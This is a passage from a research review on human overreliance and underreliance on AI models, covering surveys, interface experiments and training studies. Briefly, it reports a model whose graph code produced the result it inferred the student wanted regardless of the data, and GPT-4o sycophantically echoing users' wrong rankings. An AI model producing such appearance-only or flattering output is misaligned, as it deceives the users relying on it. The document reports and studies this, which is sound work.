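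The 66% can't refer to all employees, because *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that only 58% of employees in the same survey deliberately used AI at work, and people who don't use it can hardly rely on its output. If the 66% refers to employees who use AI, it amounts to about 38% of all employees.

The 66% figure also counts people, not outputs. A manager who sends one routine email unread and a manager who never reads a contract summary before acting on it may both be in the 66%, though only the second clearly relies too much on the model. The EY AI Sentiment Index, which Ryser and colleagues also cite, found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. Here too, someone who checks only important answers could fall outside that third and still be behaving sensibly.

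According to Ryser and colleagues, over half of the employees in the KPMG survey reported mistakes at work caused by relying on AI too much. This is better evidence of harm than the 66%, but it includes only mistakes that people noticed and were willing to admit. The survey also did not ask about correct AI answers that employees rejected, so it can't show which error is more common.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

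We would expect this result if people adjusted their effort to the tool's accuracy. Somebody who correctly believes that a model can format a table has little to think about. We would also expect it if people's confidence came from fluent prose. The researchers did not measure whether the output was right, so we can't use their survey to distinguish between these explanations. Confidence could also be a result of putting in less effort, because a person who doesn't examine an answer will find fewer reasons to doubt it.

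### Trust over months and years

Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Germany surveyed the same group of Americans six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. *From Tools to Companions*, by Luther and Sarigül, reports that intention to use AI started high and then declined, with a slight upturn. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises what appears to be the same study and reports that willingness to delegate tasks to AI fell markedly in personal contexts but stayed fairly stable for professional writing.

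The evidence is not enough to support the summary's interpretation of this as calibration, because nobody compared participants' willingness with how well AI did the tasks. People may want to write a condolence letter themselves however good the model's version would be. If the models improved at both personal and professional writing, falling willingness would be evidence against calibration.

The panel also shrank from 1,007 people to 434, according to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, so the later averages could differ partly because of who remained. The questionnaire for the second round, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave2 Survey*, defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and Alexa. Still, the study gives no support to the idea that people delegate more and more to a tool simply because they get used to it.

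For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts with much longer experience, who had worked with an AI planning system, some of them for years. The system was not a language model. The experts came to trust it although they knew its faults. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that their trust also depended on the system's transparency and consistency and on values that concerned other people.

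Those values sometimes led the experts to override plans that were correct by the system's standards, to protect colleagues' well-being. Scoring each decision against the system's right answer would count these overrides as underreliance, though they may have been good decisions about something the system left out. Frequent attempts to improve the system also disturbed the experts' trust, because they no longer knew how it would behave.

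Encountering errors does not always lower trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, most of them employed and nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about fabricated answers from ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said that such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable for someone who already expected errors. Some of the large losses probably happened during the survey, when respondents who had not known about the problem saw an example.

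### Using a tool one distrusts

Interviews help explain why people continue to use models they don't trust. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate student researchers at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. Thirty-five described fabricated output as a risk and 25 described losing trust, but 31 checked answers outside the model, and 22 had stopped using models for some tasks while using them for others. One stopped asking models for research papers because weeding out the fake ones took as long as finding real ones.

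Viana and colleagues interpret continued use as compliance with pressure from competitors and institutions. Their own counts only partly support this, since 29 participants justified their use by efficiency, 17 by institutional demands and 15 by what their peers did.

Efficiency can justify using an unreliable tool when checking is cheap. Suppose a program takes an hour to write by hand, while asking a model for it and running the tests takes 10 minutes. If the tests catch every error, and the programmer writes the program herself whenever the model fails, the average time with a model that is right with probability *p* is:

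10 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes

This is less than an hour whenever *p* is above about 17%. If her estimate of *p* falls from 80% to 50%, her average time rises from 22 minutes to 40, and she should still use the model. If a check took 40 minutes, the model would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to save her time, and the same loss of trust should make her stop using it. Programmers can therefore trust models less and still use them more, particularly if they also find quicker ways to test the code. This rule is for deciding whether to ask the model at all, whereas the earlier one is for deciding whether to check an answer she already has.

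Programmers' answers in 2026 fit this account. Nearly half said they trusted AI output only if they could easily verify it. Stack Overflow also reports that 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, where errors are easier to spot. Only 20% used it to deploy or run live systems, where an error can affect customers immediately.

Quick, easy checks are less common than the example suggests. In 2025, 66% of programmers complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. A nearly correct program can pass the tests its author thought to write. A doctoral student in Viana and colleagues' study accepted code for a graph and only later noticed that the graph stayed the same when the data changed. The code was generating the result the model had inferred the student wanted.

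### When people misjudge their own reliance

Until the graph failed to update, that student would probably have reported relying on working code. People can't report errors they haven't noticed, so a survey of overreliance will miss many of the cases that matter most. Underreliance is just as hard to report, because someone who rejects a correct answer usually believes it was wrong.

The word "trust" is also ambiguous, since it can mean belief that a model is accurate or willingness to rely on it. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents trusted ChatGPT's information completely when a mistake would be acceptable and about 70–80% when the answer had to be right. The stakes don't change the chance that an answer is correct, so the respondent was apparently describing willingness to rely on it. Two people who believe a model is equally accurate could therefore give very different trust ratings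 if one uses it to draft party invitations and the other to draft contracts.

Answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* surveyed 119 software practitioners, most of them recruited through an online platform. On rating scales, many said they often felt restless or irritable when they couldn't use a language model. When asked to describe in their own words what a day without one would be like, only a few mentioned such feelings, while 45 expected to be slower or less efficient and 35 expected little or no effect. A clear majority also said that they often "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs" to complete tasks. That question combines two behaviours, so people who agreed might skip meetings, depend on a model, or both.

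Most of these practitioners said they would not be comfortable using AI-generated code in live systems without human review, although about half often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. These answers are compatible if the review is thorough, but we can only learn whether it is by observing reviewers. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among Claude Code's permission requests, most testers approved them.

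Professionals can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, the evaluation organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

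The trial measured speed, so it does not show that the programmers accepted wrong code. But they were wrong to believe that AI saved them time, a belief that would have given them a good reason to use it. They could see how long each task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it, and better models do not make that comparison easier to judge from memory.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment later that year and reported in February 2026 that programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI.

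## Tests of interface changes

Professionals can misjudge both a model's accuracy and their own use of it, so researchers have tried changing the interface. Most of these designs aim to reduce overreliance. A design can do that by making people doubt every answer, so whether they still accept right answers matters as much as whether they reject wrong ones.

Whether a warning reduces errors depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a warning lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40% and of right advice from 80% to 75%. Experimenters often make about half of the advice wrong. Over 100 disagreements with the model on yes-or-no questions in such an experiment, the warning would prevent 5 errors from accepting wrong advice and add 2.5 from rejecting right advice, so it would look useful. At work, the model might be right in 90 of the 100 disagreements. The same warning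 would then prevent 1 error and add 4.5, so people would make more errors overall.

### Hedges and confidence labels

The easiest change is to have the model express doubt in words, so that readers know which answers to check. In 2024, Kim and others tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." in a model's answers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that such phrases reduced overreliance. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) adds that people's reactions depended heavily on the phrasing.

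In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those that began "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. The reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact gap is uncertain. Reliance fell to 4% when answers expressed slight doubt with "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's". A model could truthfully say that it is not 100% sure of an answer that is 95% likely to be right, and readers who reacted the same way would discard many correct answers.

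People also interpret labels and percentages in different ways, even though these look more precise than phrases. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

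Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot had no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence.

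People gave answers marked as high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence markings without regard to correctness, yet the markings changed ratings about as much as correctness did. The markings' effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong answers, so they raised or lowered ratings without helping people tell the two apart.

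The experiment measured opinions, not reliance. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer measurably affected their trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.5 after a right one, and it fell most after wrong answers labelled as confident. Confident mistakes might therefore make people reject later answers that are right, but the experiment could not test this because each participant saw only one answer.

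### Why a confidence cue has to predict correctness

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used confidence labels on AI advice. In the study, 184 people each answered 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, they saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

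Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The researchers report people's errors as odds, which imply approximate rates of switching.

| Confidence label | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Switched from a right answer to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 7% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

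The label strongly affected whether people accepted right advice and had a smaller but substantial effect on whether they accepted wrong advice. When the label was low, people rarely accepted advice, and they accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice.

These rates show why a confidence cue helps only as far as it predicts correctness. Suppose that every answer has a high or low confidence label and that people keep switching at the same rates however accurate the labels are. If the label is always high for right advice and low for wrong advice, they accept 65% of right advice and 12% of wrong advice. If the label is correct 80% of the time, they accept 55% and 16%. If it is correct half the time, they accept 40% and 22%, and if it is never correct, 14% and 32%.

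Fregosi and colleagues had no group without labels, so their experiment can't show whether fitting labels are better than none. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so part of the difference may come from the puzzles. With longer use and feedback, people might learn to discount a bad label, as participants in *Learning to Trust* did.

Participants also found low-confidence advice less useful, rating it at 1.87 out of 4, compared with 2.48 for high-confidence advice.

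### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations, which should let readers check a model's reasoning, have different effects from sources, which should let them check its facts. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, and varied whether each answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

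Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though explanations increased acceptance of right answers more. Few designs have done both. Sources probably did because they let readers compare the answer with something other than the model's own prose.

That benefit depends on people opening the link and on the page being real and relevant. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that did not exist. Even with links, someone would have had to read the decisions to find the errors in the Delaware brief. Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.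 Either feature could therefore lead people to stop checking too soon.

Some explanations in the experiment contradicted themselves. People accepted fewer wrong answers with these explanations than with consistent ones or with no explanation at all. The contradictions seem to have more than offset the explanations' persuasive effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight such inconsistencies. Training a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate would remove this warning.

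The evidence on contradictions is thinner than the evidence on sources. Contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. A model can contradict itself when explaining a right answer, so an interface that highlighted every contradiction might lead people to reject some right answers. The experiment did not test how often this would happen.

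### Explanation formats for radiologists

Professionals may benefit more from an explanation than laypeople, because they know enough to spot its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4 in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without the model. The other groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

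Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without the model. The gains from the brief answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians identify the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's or, when the model gave a list, the first diagnosis on it.

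| Format | Model's diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses much less often when shown step-by-step reasoning than when shown the list, but about as often as when shown the brief answer. These figures therefore don't show that reading the reasoning helped anyone catch a mistake. Radiologists also accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they didn't judge the diagnosis mainly by the reasoning.

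Part of the advantage came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a brief answer. The advantage over the brief answer remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most.

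The result for the list is surprising, because alternatives ought to remind a doctor that the first suggestion may be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. They may be right, but the formats also differed in how often they were wrong. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, the brief answer in five and the step-by-step reasoning in four, and these were not all the same cases. Nobody recorded the radiologists' opinions before they saw the advice, so some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it, as physicians in the Madrid trial often did.

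Radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so these ratings would have given a hospital little reason to avoid the list.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to make sources easier to check. It splits a model's answer about a set of scientific papers into separate claims, matches each claim with evidence from the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omitted findings. This should let a reader see which sentences need attention without searching whole papers.

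The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers from NASA. Each participant edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked the model's answers to passages in the papers.

Participants' trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, but they kept about as much of the draft in both cases. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the similarity between the draft and the final text was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 26 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest change.

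This measure also can't show whether people relied on the right parts of the draft. A researcher who deleted one false sentence and left the rest alone would score high, even though she had used the draft well, while one who rewrote sound paragraphs in his own style would score low. PaperTrail may have helped people choose better edits without changing how many they made, or it may have affected neither.

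Participants' comments suggest that lower trust did not lead to more editing partly because they were short of time. The researchers had advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others found the system slow or its windows too cramped on a laptop, and usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48.

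### Telling people about a model's limits

A developer can also describe a model's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their study of skin lesions, which used an AI that was not a language model. All participants received a general introduction to the system. One group saw no example predictions, while other groups saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction for the same lesion. That warning should help people see that even a confident prediction can be fragile.

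The researchers compared participants' trust in individual predictions with six measures of the AI's performance. On three of the six, people who had learned about the weakness differed in calibration from those who had seen no examples. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. Participants did not have to act on any prediction, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would change how often they accept right or wrong ones.

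Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But much of the 31% may be a product of the calculation. If everyone reported 70% trust without noticing how accurate their AI was, those whose AI was right 70% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right 90% of the time would appear to be 20 points off. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

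Participants, who never learned the correct diagnoses, did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing conclusion

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in one experiment. They recruited 400 American online workers, who answered two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw a changed version:

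- One version had a fixed disclaimer under every answer, which reminded people to verify the information. It should prompt them to read more carefully.
- Another highlighted in red the words that the model had been least sure of as it wrote, so that people would know where to look.
- The last gave the argument or the steps of the calculation but left out the conclusion. People had to follow the reasoning in order to take the advice.

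On the logic questions, the highlighting and the missing conclusion made people significantly better at resisting bad advice. With these two designs, people also seemed to follow good advice less often, although that decline was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved both how often people resisted bad advice and how often they followed good advice. When people estimated the contents of the jars, no design made them better at choosing which advice to follow. The disclaimer and the missing conclusion made them give the advice less weight in general, and the highlighting made them less willing to adopt good advice in full.

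Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio can rise just because people become warier. Someone who accepts 80% of good advice and 50% of bad advice has a ratio of 1.6. If she becomes warier and accepts 50% of good advice and 20% of bad, the ratio rises to 2.5, but her ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) is 0.84 in both cases. The disclaimer's result on the logic questions is more convincing than a higher ratio alone, because people followed more of the good advice as well as less of the bad.

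This result is still a weak basis for putting disclaimers on every answer. It comes from two questions, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the disclaimer group and the group with plain advice. The disclaimer was the same under right and wrong answers, so it could help only by making people read more carefully, and Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore it over time. Their measure of overreliance also includes people who switched from one wrong answer to another, which must have happened often because only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right.

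The highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice. One reason may be that a word's low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about a fact. If "large" and "big" would both suit a sentence, the model gives each a lower probability, and the interface may highlight a word that doesn't need checking. People took significantly longer to work through the advice when the conclusion was missing.

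In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Users' reported confidence would therefore be a poor measure of whether such a design works.

### Answering first and forced pauses

Another way to make people think is to hide the model's advice until they have answered themselves. They can then compare the two answers, and they can't simply adopt the first one they see. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step reduced overreliance. It may also increase underreliance by anchoring people to their own initial answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic suggestions help doctors much less if they arrive after the doctor has formed a hypothesis. Bo and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues had every participant answer first, so neither experiment measured the effect of that step.

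A pause is simpler, because it gives people time to consider the advice without requiring any input. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested two kinds of pause with laypeople who answered school science questions. Participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every question. In one group, those who had just reported trust above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This reduced overreliance and improved their final decisions. In another group, those who had reported trust below 5 saw a false message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking. This did not make them noticeably more willing to accept correct advice.

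A ten-second pause on each of 100 answers adds up to about 17 minutes. That saves time if it prevents one error that would take an hour to repair, but not if the error would take five minutes. The benefit may also shrink with use, as people may learn to wait out the pause without reading. Anthropic's testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

### Help that depends on the user's trust

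Srinivasan and Thomason reasoned that people who trust an AI too little need different help from people who trust it too much. They tested this with laypeople and with doctors recruited online, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, answered again and then learned the correct answer. In most of the tests, the AI was simulated.

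The doctors' trust in the AI was related to both overreliance and underreliance. When they had initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they accepted it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they had initially disagreed with a correct one, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. In these disagreements, they rejected correct diagnoses more often than they accepted wrong ones, so underreliance was the larger problem in this group.

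When trust was below 5, the adaptive system added an argument for the AI's answer, which reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the group. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Doctors benefited from both. But their accuracy fell when the system showed them a supporting argument every time, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations also make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

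The researchers also tested the idea on laypeople, with 30 in each group, using a real language model (a small version of Llama). The table shows the results when trust was low or high.

| Measure | Ordinary advice | Adaptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
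| Right final decisions, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum of the error rates shows whether people got better at judging advice or just became more cautious. The sum is 100% for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, however cautious they are. A sum of 83.5% means that people accepted right advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With adaptive help, this gap grew to 31.8 points, so people did get better at telling right advice from wrong.

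That improvement may be overstated. The help could change people's later trust, so the moments of low and high trust in the two groups may have involved different people and questions. The supporting arguments for the simulated AI's advice also came with a 15-second wait, so some of their effect may be due to the extra time. High trust is also sometimes appropriate. If a model is much more accurate than its user, a counterargument could lead the user to reject a good answer.

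The design would also be hard to use at work, because it requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the model at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of answers and outcomes. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust, and none of their methods identified moments of low or high trust well. An employer could ask users to rate their trust after each answer, but that would be a nuisance. The participants also learned the correct answer each time, which most professionals don't.

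### The designs compared

In the table, "fell" means people accepted fewer wrong answers when it appears under overreliance, and rejected fewer right ones when it appears under underreliance. Effects are relative to the same advice without the design, unless the table lists another comparison.

| Design | Participants | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Professionals tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
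| Hedged wording | Kim and others' 2024 experiment | Fell, depending on the phrase | Not established | No |
| Confidence and source indicators | Warren and colleagues: 5,151 adults | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Fitting confidence labels, compared with misleading ones | Fregosi and colleagues: 184 adults | Lower | Lower | No |
| Explanations | Kim and colleagues: 308 people | Rose | Fell | No |
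| Clickable sources | Kim and colleagues: 308 people | Fell | Fell | No |
| Contradictions in explanations | Kim and colleagues: 308 people | Fell | Not tested | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with a brief answer | Spitzer and colleagues: 101 radiologists across four groups | About the same | Slightly lower | Yes |
| List of five diagnoses, compared with a brief answer | Spitzer and colleagues: 101 radiologists across four groups | Higher | Slightly higher | Yes |
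| Evidence for each claim | Martin-Boyle and colleagues: 26 NASA researchers | Not measured separately; no clear change in editing | Not measured separately | Yes |
| Disclosure of a model's weakness | Ventura and colleagues: 418 laypeople across five groups | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Fixed disclaimer | Bo and colleagues: about 100 online workers per group | Fell on logic questions | Fell on logic questions | No |
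| Highlighted uncertain words | Bo and colleagues: about 100 online workers per group | Fell on logic questions | Rose on estimates, by the strictest measure | No |
| Missing conclusion | Bo and colleagues: about 100 online workers per group | Fell on both tasks | Rose on estimates, by the loosest measure | No |
| 10-second pause when trust is high | Srinivasan and Thomason: laypeople | Fell | No rise large enough to cancel the gain | No |
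| Arguments for or against the advice, depending on trust | Srinivasan and Thomason: 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per group | Fell when trust was high | Fell when trust was low | Yes, with a simulated AI |

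## Tests of training, feedback and the order of work

An employer that can't change a tool's interface can still train its staff, tell them how accurate the tool is or decide when they should consult it. "AI training" can mean at least four things:

- General AI literacy explains how language models work and why they make mistakes.
- Prompting skill is knowing how to ask for what one needs and how to follow up a poor answer.
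- Practice on cases with known answers lets people judge a model's output and then learn whether they judged it correctly.
- Instruction on a tool's failures tells people which kinds of task a particular model tends to get wrong.

General AI literacy training gives the same warning about every answer, so it most likely makes people more cautious about all of them. Practice and instruction could also help them decide which answers to doubt.

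Some trials of training don't measure reliance. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., compared training that presented AI as a "thought partner" with standard training on Microsoft's Copilot. It measured document quality and employees' experience and beliefs, so it can't show whether either course helped employees reject wrong output.

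### General literacy and warnings

A short lesson on ChatGPT's limits made Estonian school students reject more of its right answers but did not clearly reduce how many wrong ones they accepted. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave final-year students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The 36 students in the analysis then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, including four wrong answers, and decided whether to use each one.

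Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% among those who read the shorter one, a difference that could easily be chance. They rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 with the longer text and 0.7 with the shorter one. The longer text made students warier, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

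These students also usually failed to solve the puzzle themselves after rejecting a wrong answer. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

The lesson took under four minutes, so the result is weak evidence about longer courses. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students for reading the intervention text in less than 30 seconds, but apparently excluded nobody from the other group for careless reading, so the students left in each group may have differed in diligence.

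Warnings did not help in an experiment on image classification either, though its AI was not a language model. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account by TRR 318, the German research centre that ran the study, reports that the AI's advice got worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical tended to lower their performance.

AI literacy scores are a poor measure of reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took a role-playing tutorial on how models learn reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, by 0.43 points in the tutorial group and 0.37 in the control group, perhaps because both groups' lessons discussed AI's limitations.

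### Prompting skill

A longer, more practical course produced better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how models fail, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their replies. Two days after the workshop, all the students worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the model needed.

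Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the other students accepted 66.7%. When workshop students used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other students. Their judgements of whether a reply was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was complete, which is a sensible guide because the incomplete prompts mostly produced poor replies.

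The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would give, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 students attended but missed the test. Workshop students also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts, and the effects on the two kinds of prompt did not differ significantly. The students may have become more selective, or just less willing to use any prompt that someone else had written.

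In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested lessons for adults. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. Halfway through, everyone watched a video on AI literacy. One group then received general prompting advice, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask the model for criticism and evidence.

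GPT-4o gave worse advice to people whose own first ranking was worse. After the special lesson, it was much less likely to repeat a wrong item in the same position, but it repeated users' wrong items about as often overall. Users' final rankings did not measurably improve. The abstract says the lesson improved the AI's advice, but the results show less exact copying and no gain in accuracy. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether prompting advice is better than none. In the consulting experiment described earlier, consultants who received a short overview of GPT-4 did no better on the task that misled the model, and seemed to do worse.

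### Practice and instruction on failures

Practice with known answers has the best laboratory support. Jones and colleagues found that people matched their reliance to a model's record only when they learned the correct answers. However, the researchers measured reliance immediately after four rounds of feedback. The effect of a training course would have to last for weeks after the feedback stopped, and there seem to be no published trials of such a course for professionals who use language models.

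Telling people where a model fails is quicker, provided that its failures have a pattern. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a type of task is worth a warning:

coverage = model's errors on this type ÷ all its errors

error ratio = model's errors on this type ÷ its right answers on this type

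A warning about "complex problem solving" might cover many of a model's errors but have a low error ratio, so people who followed it would give up many right answers. The researchers looked for types with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three is wrong. In a set of school maths problems, they found five such types for GPT-3.5, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Instruction may therefore help less as models improve, if the remaining errors are more scattered.

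A warning also helps only people who have a better alternative to the model. The model's accuracy on a type of task is 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio), so at a ratio of 0.5 it is right 67% of the time, or on 20 of 30 problems. Avoiding the model would raise that score to 27 for someone who gets 90% right alone, but lower it to 15 for someone who gets 50% right alone.

This could explain why Mozannar and others earlier found that teaching people GPT-3.5's weaknesses did not make them more accurate when they used it. Stringham and colleagues gave the same lesson to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, but asked them when they would use the model. Eighteen got better at anticipating its failures.

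Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Participants also saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and no comparison group took the test twice without the lesson. The study measured whether people said they would use the model, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected its wrong answers.

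### What the trial of trained doctors tested

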